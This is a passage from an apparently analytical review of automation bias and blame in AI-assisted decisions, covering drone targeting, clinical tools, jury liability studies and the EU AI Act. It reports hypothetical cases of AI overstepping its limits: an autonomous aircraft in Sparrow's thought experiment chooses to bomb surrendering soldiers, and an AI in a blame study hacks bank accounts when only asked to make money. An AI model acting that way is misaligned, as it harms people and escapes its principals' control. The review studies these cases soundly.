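None of the surveys described here measured whether target recognition or terminal guidance changes whom pilots attack. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, writes that there is little research on the moral and psychological effects of autonomous weapons on their users. He disagrees with those who expect such weapons to spare soldiers from moral injury. He thinks the operator of an autonomous weapon may feel responsible for what it does, just as a company commander can feel responsible for what his marines do out of his sight.

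Alexander offers this as theory and has no data on operators. The comparison with a commander is also imperfect, because a commander trains his marines and can talk to them, while an operator may have little idea why his weapon selected one person over another. That might make him feel less responsible, or he might still feel responsible for a death he can't explain.

Drone video could help answer the question about decisions. Where an armed force has kept its recordings, researchers could find attacks in which a bystander appeared after the pilot had chosen the target, and compare how often pilots broke off with and without terminal guidance. They would have to exclude attacks in which jamming had cut the link, because those pilots could no longer see or steer the drone and so could not choose whether to break off.

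## Clinicians: machine advice in decisions about patients

A doctor might ask software whether a brain scan shows a bleed, and then whether the patient is likely to survive if kept on a ventilator for another month. The question about the scan has a right answer, although getting it wrong may kill the patient. Whether to keep him on the ventilator depends not only on his chance of survival but also on what he would have wanted, how much suffering a small chance of recovery is worth, and sometimes who else needs the bed. Researchers have studied machine advice about scans and drugs for more than twenty years but have done very little on decisions like whether to continue ventilation.

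### Wrong advice about scans and drugs

The early medical studies found the same two errors that the students made in Skitka's simulated flying task. In 2004, Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues reported omission errors among people reading mammograms, who missed more cancers when the software failed to mark them. In 2014, Kate Goddard and colleagues reported commission errors among British family doctors, some of whom changed a correct prescription after receiving wrong advice.

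The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from following wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly. Its last column combines the other two columns into a rough estimate for the last 40 mammograms.

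| Experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 62 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 | 64 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 71 |

A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Only the very experienced group did better, and only slightly. The others rejected a fair number of good suggestions and still missed most of the bad ones. But these figures only compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so we can't tell how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly unaided. The software's 30 per cent error rate was also higher than hospitals would accept.

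Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* that doctors can be much harder to mislead. They put 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each one, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw a recommendation that the researchers had made up. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous, such as a large increase in the drug for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

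Doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the dangerous recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The abstract's figure of 92 per cent for the dangerous ones includes doctors who only asked for a senior colleague's opinion, so 83 against 29 is the fairer comparison. On one of the two dangerous recommendations, the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind, but the doctors changed their dose only 5 per cent of the time.

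These doctors had several advantages over the radiologists. The bad doses were extreme, the doctors weren't rushed, and the researchers had told them that the software hadn't been tested on patients in real time. The doctors had also chosen a dose before they saw the advice. Deciding first didn't protect Holbrook's students, but they had only glimpsed their photographs. It probably protects people only if they had good reasons for their decision.

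Festor and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of 19 of the doctors. The doctors looked at dangerous recommendations more than safe ones, but they didn't look more at the software's explanations or go back to the patient's chart. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from what they already knew, which is another reason to doubt that explanations will help doctors catch many errors.

Rejecting safe advice can also do harm. If one recommendation in a hundred were dangerous and doctors behaved as they did here, they would reject about 35 safe recommendations for every dangerous one. This may not do much harm in sepsis, because nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient and a doctor who rejects a safe dose may choose another safe one. It would do more harm if the software's advice were usually better than the doctor's own decision.

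Trials of language models have found physicians both accepting wrong advice and failing to use good advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial in which a language model's diagnoses swayed physicians even when the model was wrong. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it must have ignored good advice or failed to ask for it. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a doctor who overrules one today is more likely to be rejecting a correct answer.

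In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers couldn't distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. They call this compelling evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. The evidence is weaker than that, because copied and independent notes would look alike if the chatbot usually reached the conclusion a physician would have reached alone.

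### Prompting doctors to talk about dying

Only four studies seem to come close to testing how a machine's advice changes clinicians' decisions when values conflict. They are a trial in cancer clinics, two experiments with patients' records or written cases, and the triage simulation by van der Waa and colleagues. Only the trial measured what happened to patients.

The trial concerned serious illness conversations, in which a clinician asks what patients understand about their illness and what matters most to them. Raising the subject too early may frighten someone who has years to live, but waiting too long may mean that a patient spends his last weeks on chemotherapy he would have refused. Oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to twelve months, so they often raise the subject too late.

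*Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to change this at nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania. An algorithm estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians got an email that showed how their number of conversations compared with their colleagues' and listed up to six high-risk patients with appointments the following week. Unless they had opted out, clinicians also got a text on the morning of each appointment reminding them to consider a conversation. The clinics started at different times, in random order, so those still waiting could serve as a comparison.

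*Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the results after 40 weeks and 20,506 patients. Clinicians recorded a serious illness conversation at 13.5 per cent of appointments with high-risk patients, up from 3.4 per cent. The increase is large, but clinicians were far from simply following the software, since they still recorded no conversation at about six in seven of these appointments.

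The rate of conversations with lower-risk patients rose from 0.9 to 3.0 per cent. The prompts seem to have reminded clinicians to think about death in general, which is the opposite of an omission error. If clinicians had come to rely on the list, they might have stopped thinking about patients who weren't on it. That would have been a serious problem, because the algorithm had not classed 44 per cent of the patients who died as high-risk.

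Manz and colleagues counted more conversations as an improvement, along with less cancer treatment in the last two weeks of life. The share of dying patients who got such treatment fell from 10.4 to 7.5 per cent. There are reasons to doubt that the prompts caused much of this fall:

- The researchers' adjusted estimate is that the odds of late treatment fell by three quarters, which would mean a drop from 10.4 to about 3 per cent. The gap between that and the raw figures is large, and only 24 patients in the comparison group had late treatment at all.
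- Among the high-risk patients, whose doctors got the texts, the raw rate barely fell (from 8.3 to 7.2 per cent).
- Deaths in hospital, intensive-care stays and the use of hospices didn't change significantly.

Even a real fall wouldn't show that patients got what they wanted, since some people want treatment to the end. The trial didn't measure patients' mood or quality of life.

The study also can't separate the effect of the algorithm's predictions from that of the reminders. Clinicians had already been getting emails for about a year that compared them with colleagues, so the list and the texts more likely caused the increase. Manz and colleagues suspect that sending the texts by default may have mattered most. Texting doctors about every patient over 75, without using an algorithm, might have had some of the same effect.

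In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction without the reminders. They gave 51 oncologists three written cases of advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated how long each patient would live and said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care and discuss plans for future care. They then saw an algorithm's prediction and answered again.

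The share of accurate estimates rose from 55 to 76 per cent. The rise partly reflects oncologists' willingness to adopt the number they were given, because the researchers built the algorithm's predictions around the same figures they used to judge accuracy. The oncologists hardly changed their decisions, altering only one of 153 answers about palliative care (0.7 per cent) and two of 153 about planning (1.3 per cent).

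Many oncologists could still have changed their answer to yes. At first, only 43 per cent recommended palliative care for the patient with the best prognosis, although guidelines recommend it for all three patients. The oncologists may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, or the prediction may not have changed their view of the patient enough to change their recommendation. But the result fits the trial in Pennsylvania quite well. Telling doctors that a patient will probably die soon may have little effect unless something also prompts them to act on it.

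Reviews can make the evidence look more extensive than it is. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) applications for use in cancer pathways* cites two studies in which conversations increased from 3.4 to 13.5 per cent, but these are almost certainly two reports of the Pennsylvania trial. *Mapping study on AI-based technologies in palliative care* covers 57 studies, but only two used a predictive model on patients during treatment.

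### Who gets the intensive-care bed

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) studied a decision closer to a choice between patients. They asked 32 doctors in Vienna to imagine that the pandemic had left too few intensive-care beds. Each doctor read the records of 59 real patients. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of surviving in intensive care, saw an estimate from software, gave a second estimate, and chose between intensive care and palliative care.

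The researchers measured the software's influence by dividing how far a doctor's estimate moved by the gap between the doctor's first estimate and the software's. A doctor who started at 40 per cent, saw the software's estimate of 52 and moved to 44 would score a third, which was the median. In 30 per cent of cases, doctors didn't change their estimate at all. In the rest, they typically moved about halfway to the software's estimate.

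The median shift was only four percentage points, but that could decide who gets a bed. Doctors admitted 5 per cent of the patients whose chance of survival they put at 30 per cent, about half of those at 51 and 95 per cent of those at 71. On these figures, raising the estimate by four points would increase the chance of a bed from 50 to about 64 per cent for a borderline patient, but only from 5 to about 9 per cent for a patient at 30.

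That calculation assumes that doctors' estimates determined their admissions, but some doctors may have picked an estimate to fit a decision they had already made. Doctors also chose between intensive and palliative care only after seeing the software's estimate, so we don't know what they would have chosen without it. Laxar and colleagues measured the software's influence but didn't say which admissions were right.

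Half of the time, the software gave reasons for its estimate. These were partly invented, and their weights were randomly generated. The reasons made no significant difference to how far doctors moved. But when the researchers later asked doctors how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the one with reasons and 4 to the one without. A hospital that judged explanations by how much doctors liked them could easily be misled. The doctors had a fair idea of how much the software had influenced them, unlike the Australian trainees with their labels.

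The software only estimated who would survive. The doctors still had to decide how much survival should count against a patient's age or someone else's need. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded work on this moral part of the decision. Its *In the Moment* programme studies whether people are more willing to hand decisions to an AI whose priorities match their own.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes triage scenarios that researchers wrote for this kind of work. The scenarios often have no right answer, and each option reflects a high or low level of some trait, such as aversion to risk. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues then measured the priorities of 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. The traits included how far the staff favoured casualties from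 their own unit and how far they favoured casualties who weren't to blame for what had happened.

Staff trusted an AI more when its choices resembled their own, though the correlation was weak (about 0.22). When forced to choose, those willing to delegate picked an AI matched to them over a standard one 85 per cent of the time. This shows which AI they would rather delegate to, but not whether advice changes what a medic does.

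In these studies, a "better" AI means one that agrees more closely with its user. Such agreement could make moral advice less useful. A medic who unfairly favours his own unit would get software with the same bias, and would trust it more because of that bias. Software that sometimes disagreed with him might do more good, if he listened to it.

The UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, ran its own version of the experiment in October 2025 (*Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, March 2026). Medics reviewed the decisions of a supposed lead medic and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. This design isolates the effect of shared priorities well, but it can't show whether medics treat a machine's judgement differently from a person's. Dstl hadn't released results when the article appeared. DARPA (2022) planned to move on to mass-casualty events in its second phase, but according to Kitware's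 *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), that phase extended the work to cybersecurity.

### Life support and what the patient would want

Doctors in Amsterdam have built a tool to help decide whether to continue a patient's life support. Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, gave 36 intensive-care doctors 25 imaginary patients each. For each patient, the doctor chose to continue treatment, continue for a trial week, or withdraw it. The researchers fitted a statistical model to these choices. A doctor can enter a patient's details and see the percentage of colleagues expected to make each choice. In the paper's example, the model predicted that 9 per cent would continue treatment.

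The model shows the doctors' values unusually clearly. If the patient or family would probably find the expected disabilities unacceptable, the odds of continuing treatment rather than withdrawing it fell by a factor of about 27. The difference between a patient of 40 and one of 85 with the same prognosis mattered even more, because each additional 15 years of age cut the odds by a factor of about six. Doctors had said in earlier discussions that the expected length of stay would matter, but it had no significant effect on their choices.

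A hospital could use this to start an argument about whether age should count so heavily. But a doctor who wants to continue treatment might see "9 per cent" and stop arguing for it. Thoral and colleagues recognise that the tool may reinforce majority opinion, which is partly why they chose to display percentages instead of a recommendation. I doubt this makes much difference, since 9 per cent is a fairly clear hint. They haven't yet tested how the tool affects decisions.

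The percentage describes what 36 Dutch doctors would do, which isn't evidence about what is right for the patient. In similar experiments, members of the public were more likely than doctors and nurses to choose withdrawal. A tool trained on the choices of patients and families might therefore give different advice about the same person.

Other researchers want software to predict what an unconscious patient would choose. None of the four studies tested such a tool on clinicians. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) reports what people thought of an AI that could speak for a patient. One participant wanted it to "remove the emotion part" and leave the decision to a person. That might help relatives who are too upset to think clearly, but an unemotional AI could poorly represent a patient whose strongest wish is to avoid dying frightened in a hospital.

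Researchers could test these predictions more easily than most moral advice. They could ask patients who are still well what they would want, and ask their relatives to guess the answers with and without the software. Relatives who abandoned a correct guess because of the software would show automation bias in a decision about values. The study would not test whether a doctor should follow a patient's wishes, since there might be reasons not to, such as a shortage of beds.

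### How far medicine resembles targeting

The biggest difference is that patients can often take part in the decision, whereas a man whom software has labelled a fighter can't see or dispute the label. In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, trainee doctors insisted that patients should choose whether to hear how long they might live. Patients can also act on a prediction themselves. *Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids* describes a calculator that estimates the risks of surgery. After seeing their scores, 58 patients, or 39 per cent, considered delaying the operation to get fitter first.

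*Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* describes another trial, which will send prompts to clinicians, patients or both. Military targeting has no equivalent of a prompt to the patient, though an officer assigned to argue that the man in the video is a civilian might come closest.

Doctors also tend to have more time and more people to ask. In the mock ward, junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70 per cent of the time, and seniors 28 per cent. But the doctors in Vienna spent about three minutes on each patient, and a medic with twenty casualties may have less. A drone crew that follows a man for days and consults a lawyer has more time than either. Conclusions about haste should carry over better between a medic and a gunner than between a medic and an oncologist.

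Hospitals can check predictions against deaths because they usually find out whether a patient lived, whereas a drone crew may never learn whom it killed. In Pennsylvania, 35 per cent of the high-risk patients died during the study, compared with 3 per cent of the others. This check fails when doctors withdraw life support because software predicts death, since the patient then dies and the prediction looks correct. Similarly, if an army counts every man it kills as a fighter, its targeting software will always appear correct.

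Nearly two thirds of the high-risk patients were still alive at the end of the study, because the researchers deliberately set the threshold low, at a 10 per cent risk of death. That error rate would be monstrous for a list of people to bomb, but it is acceptable when the software prompts a conversation, which a patient who survives may still find useful.

Some conclusions from the military experiments probably apply to doctors. People in both fields follow wrong advice when they can't easily judge the case themselves, and better training only partly prevents this. The finding that cadets feel less responsible with a machine's help is harder to extend to doctors. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, asked 68 clinicians to rate responsibility in three imaginary cases, and the ratings didn't differ significantly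 between cases. But every case involved an AI, so the study can't show whether clinicians would have felt more responsible without one. The delay between a decision and its consequences may also matter, as it did in van der Waa's simulation, because the consequences of decisions in cancer care often come late.

The cancer studies give armies a reason to worry about alerts and default settings as well as the accuracy of their software. Oncologists who got a better estimate made the same decisions, while a package of lists and reminders roughly quadrupled the rate of conversations. If operators respond in the same way, a more accurate estimate of civilian deaths may not stop many strikes by itself, and a message reminding crews to consider each target on a list could cause many. This is a big leap from oncology, because doctors mainly need reminding to have a conversation that is nearly always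 a good idea, while a crew deciding whether to bomb a house is already thinking about it.

Armies could copy the trial's design. An army giving new targeting software to twenty units can seldom equip them all on the same day, so it could draw lots for the order. It could then compare strikes called off and civilians killed in units with the software and units still waiting for it. It would not have to randomize any strikes. The enemy might change tactics partway through, but that would affect both groups, just as a new cancer drug would have affected all nine clinics.

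## Who is blamed when an assisted decision does harm

When software recommends a strike that kills a farmer, one worry is that nobody can fairly be blamed, because no person understood or controlled enough of what happened. The opposite worry is that the operator will get all the blame because he was closest to the decision, although other people had more influence over it.

Both worries depend on the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have controlled and reasonably foreseen. A driver whose wheel comes off isn't to blame for the crash if she had the car checked regularly and had no reason to expect trouble.

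### The responsibility gap

We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that neither can predict, even in principle, what a machine that keeps learning will do, so neither can fairly be blamed for it. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility.

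*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) reconstructs a thought experiment in which the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow argues that its programmers aren't responsible, because it has learned from experience since they finished with it, and that its commander isn't, because he couldn't control its choice. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The machine can't be punished, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible, and that armies must not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to be answerable for the killing.

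The argument is much weaker for decision support. An operator sees the software's recommendation before he acts and can refuse it, so he doesn't have to predict it. He has control, but he may lack knowledge. Suppose the software labels a farmer a fighter and the video is too poor to show otherwise. If the operator had no reason to doubt the label, he may be blameless. But the people who tested the software could have known that it mislabels, for example, one man in twenty, even if they couldn't have predicted this particular mistake, and a commander decided to use it anyway. If they were careless about that risk, they are to blame. If everyone took reasonable care, the farmer's death was a terrible accident of a kind that also happens in armies without computers.

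A gap in explanation seems more likely than a gap in blame. Kneer and Christen describe work by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who separate the question of whom to blame from that of who can explain what happened. An inquiry might easily establish who approved a strike but be unable to find out why the software picked the target.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system does harm, the human can end up with the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it. The title refers to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

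One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators, who thought there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish points out that managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

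She argues that the operators got far more of the blame than their share of control justified, though she doesn't deny that they made things worse. Her argument is persuasive about Three Mile Island, but she chose famous accidents that illustrate the idea, so we can't infer from them how often operators are blamed this way.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, but she was writing before it was clear whether the safety driver would be charged. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. That fits Elish's pattern, although the driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She may deserve some blame and still have taken blame that belongs to others.

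The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone are compatible, because the first could cause the second. The philosopher John Danaher, whose argument Kneer and Christen also discuss, thinks people want to punish somebody whenever they see harm. If nobody deserves punishment, they may pick a scapegoat, and the operator is an obvious candidate.

### Whom observers blame

Surveys can show where people place the blame, which matters a great deal to an operator facing an inquiry, but they can't settle the moral question of whether anyone deserves it.

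Kneer and Christen gave a version of Sparrow's case to 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Half of the participants read about an experienced human pilot, and the other half about an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". The two groups considered the bombing equally wrong. Participants held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but those in the United States and Germany still rated its moral responsibility above the middle of a seven-point scale. They held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI, a medium-sized effect in all three countries (between 0.58 and 0.73 standard deviations).

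People moved some of the responsibility up the chain of command, and the average for pilot and commander together hardly changed. But they assigned part of that responsibility to a machine that nobody can punish. The AI also acted without an operator, so the experiment leaves out the person Elish worries about.

In *AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, participants read about a missile attack on terrorists who were preparing a suicide bombing, with a child in the blast zone. Commanders had approved the attack, and then a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched the missile or cancelled the attack. In the first of three studies, with 720 people, 26 per cent thought the human pilot was wrong to cancel and 15 per cent thought he was wrong to launch. The pattern reversed for the machines, with 20 per cent objecting to cancelling and 28 per cent to launching. These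 figures exclude the many participants who denied that a machine could be a moral agent (29 per cent of those who read about the AI and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone).

Malle and colleagues think people excused the pilot who launched because he was following orders. In a later study, people blamed an ordinary pilot over 20 points more for cancelling than for launching, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap was only 8.5 points for a pilot whose commanders had given him full authority to decide. The difference between the two gaps fell just short of statistical significance. If it is real, an army that wants operators to stop bad strikes should tell everyone in advance that operators have the authority to do so. But more than 80 per cent of participants wanted this strike to go ahead, and they might have blamed a pilot less for cancelling an unpopular one.

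People seem to judge the supervisor of an automated car by a different standard. *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments* (2023) reports three experiments in which 1,811 people considered crashes where some harm was unavoidable. Participants judged ordinary drivers by whether they had minimised the harm, but judged people monitoring a self-driving car by whether they had acted, favouring those who had. They may have favoured action because a safety driver's job is to step in, whereas Malle's pilot was there to carry out an approved attack. An operator could therefore be blamed for overruling the software or for failing to overrule it, depending on what people think the operator's job is.

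In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) measured punishment as a change in pay. In Germany, 149 people solved logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine what someone else earned. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm programmed to be equally accurate. The person affected could then raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4. After a bad result, choosers who had used the algorithm ended up with 44 cents more on average than those who had relied on their own answers. Delegating to a person made a difference of only 10 cents.

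Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment, but their evidence for this is weak. The 44 cents was statistically significant and the 10 cents wasn't, but they didn't test whether the two amounts differed. By a rough calculation from their figures, the difference isn't significant. Choosers who used the algorithm also did 32 cents better after a good result, so people may simply have liked the decision to use it. Participants also made little use of this supposed way to evade punishment. About 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that could easily be chance.

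Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a pattern closer to a moral crumple zone. In four studies, about 1,800 people read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Nothing indicated which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave a human 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI rather than a person. They did this even when they imagined being the human.

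The scale probably exaggerates the effect, because people had to give any points they took from one member of the pair to the other. Someone who thinks software can't be responsible for anything would have to give the human all 100 points, even if they didn't think the human had behaved any worse. The scale also left out the bank's managers and the software's developers, who Elish thinks escape blame.

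The Belgian cadets felt less responsible with a machine's help, which seems to conflict with this result. But their study compared a machine's help with very little help, while Nyilasy's participants had either an AI or a human partner. Having any partner may make people feel less responsible, and a human partner may do so more than an AI.

Another reason for the mixed results is that people tend to blame whoever chose the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had about 160 people judge an AI that hacked into bank accounts. When the user had told it to hack, people blamed the user more than the AI (87 versus 47 out of 100). When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI had chosen to hack, they blamed the AI more (74 versus 50). Kneer's AI pilot likewise chose to kill the prisoners. An operator who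 approves a recommended strike falls between these cases, because the software picked the target and he agreed to it. For blame, his approval is probably closer to choosing the target himself.

Carro and Lagnado also found that people thought the user had contributed less to the harm when the story mentioned the AI's developer. This supports Elish's concern about news coverage. If reporters describe only the operator and the software, readers may blame the operator for things the developer did.

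Blame may depend less on how a report describes an AI than on how much experience the reader has of AI. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose dangerous advice led to a death. One version described the program as an agent that knew things and made an error, and the other described it as a tool. On a scale from 1 to 100, students gave the AI an average of 50 points for responsibility in the first version and 49 in the second. Petersen and Almor report that the wording had an effect among students with little experience of AI, and say the agent wording made people hold the company that created the program less responsible. But the company's average was slightly higher with that wording (72 against 69), so the claim about the company depends heavily on their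 statistical model. The quarter of students with the least experience of AI gave the program 60 points, and the quarter with the most gave it 34.

### Doctors who overrule the software

Jurors are often the observers who matter most for doctors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 American adults to judge an imaginary lawsuit. An AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

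Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. The table rearranges both sets of results by the dose the patient received. (The German doctors' 6.07 appears in the paper as 60.07, which must be a misprint.)

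| Who judged | Standard dose, AI for it | Standard dose, AI against it | Nonstandard dose, AI for it | Nonstandard dose, AI against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In the first experiment, doctors gained 1.22 points when the dose they gave matched the AI's advice, whichever dose it was, and 0.68 points for giving the standard dose. Rejecting unorthodox advice from the AI didn't make doctors any safer, though legal scholars had worried that they would be punished for following it.

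Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated this result. The pattern among Americans was the same, but the benefit of the AI's support was only 0.42 points, about a third of what the earlier study found. The two teams recruited people through different companies, so we can't conclude that Americans had become less impressed by AI. The benefit was even smaller among ordinary Germans.

Because the patient was always harmed, a doctor who rejected the AI's advice had usually rejected advice that looked better in hindsight. Neither experiment included a doctor without an AI, so they can't show whether having an AI makes a lawsuit riskier for the doctor.

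In an experiment reported in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. In the brain case, 56 per cent sided against a radiologist who had no AI. An AI that had also missed the bleed gave the radiologist little protection, lowering the figure only to 50 per cent. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, the figure rose to nearly 75 per cent.

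Jurors were less likely to side against the radiologist when they were told how often the AI made mistakes. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, only a third of jurors who knew how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan sided against the radiologist. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people otherwise tend to assume that AI is perfect.

The same team then tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes how 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found that he had failed in his duty when he read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. When he read it both before and after seeing the result, 53 per cent found that he had failed, which is close to the figure for a radiologist with no AI. The jurors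 may have been impressed by his independent judgement or just by the extra effort. Testing a case in which he read the scan twice after seeing the result would help to separate these explanations. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would also help the radiologist when the AI had missed the problem.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because disagreement is too risky. Patients would then get unnecessary scans and treatment. Fear of blame could also make a drone operator defer to software, and the pressure on him could be worse. If he ignores a label of "fighter" and the man later kills someone, the label will be evidence against him, but if he fires and the man was a farmer, he can point to the label in his defense.

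### When accountability makes people check

Fear of blame can also have the opposite effect, as in the simulated flying experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) that Cummings cites. Among students using an automated aid, those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Answering for something narrower, such as how fast they responded, didn't help in the same way. The researchers thought that students made omission errors because their attention lapsed, and commission errors because they didn't take other information into account and believed the aid had better judgement.

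What people are accountable for therefore matters a lot. An air force that holds crews accountable for how many targets they process in an hour shouldn't expect them to check each one more carefully. Similarly, if juries punish radiologists mainly for disagreeing with the AI, radiologists are accountable more for agreeing with it than for being accurate.

Accountability also can't help people who have no way to check the software. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right and enough time to look at them. An operator needs evidence that doesn't come from the software, such as the original video, enough time to study it, and the authority to say no without being punished for the delay. If he has only a label and four seconds, telling him that he will have to answer for the result gives him a reason to worry but no way to do better, and makes him a moral crumple zone by design.

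Even when operators have enough time, holding them accountable might not improve their moral decisions, because they can't check an instrument to find out how many bystander deaths a target justifies. Operators who have to defend that judgment may instead think about what their commander wants to hear. Armies could reduce this problem by having operators explain their reasons to a reviewer outside their chain of command, whose views they don't know. Researchers could test this by giving operators the same bad moral advice and changing only who will review their decisions.

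### What the law requires

Criminal law can hold a commander responsible for crimes his subordinates commit, a doctrine called command responsibility. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, applies it to a military commander whose forces commit crimes because he failed to control them properly. He is responsible if he knew about the crimes, or should have known in the circumstances, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent them, stop them or report them for prosecution.

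The words "should have known" make it harder for a commander to escape blame by not asking questions. If he has received reports that crews are approving strikes on civilians without looking at the video, he can't easily plead ignorance. But the rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and software can't commit one. An operator who honestly believed a false label generally hasn't committed a war crime either, because the court usually requires intent and knowledge. If the operator committed no crime, the commander can't be held responsible under this rule, even if he knew the software was unreliable. He could still be guilty of a separate crime, for example if he ordered attacks knowing they would hit civilians. His army could also discipline him for negligence.

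The European Union's AI Act regulates the conditions under which people supervise AI. For systems it classes as high-risk, supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign its supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements matter because a law that demands a human supervisor also provides someone to blame, and a supervisor without training or authority could easily become a scapegoat.

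These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as triaging emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital will have to give the people who supervise its triage software the authority to overrule it. The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't require an army to give its drone operators the same authority.

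## What wartime records of AI-assisted targeting show

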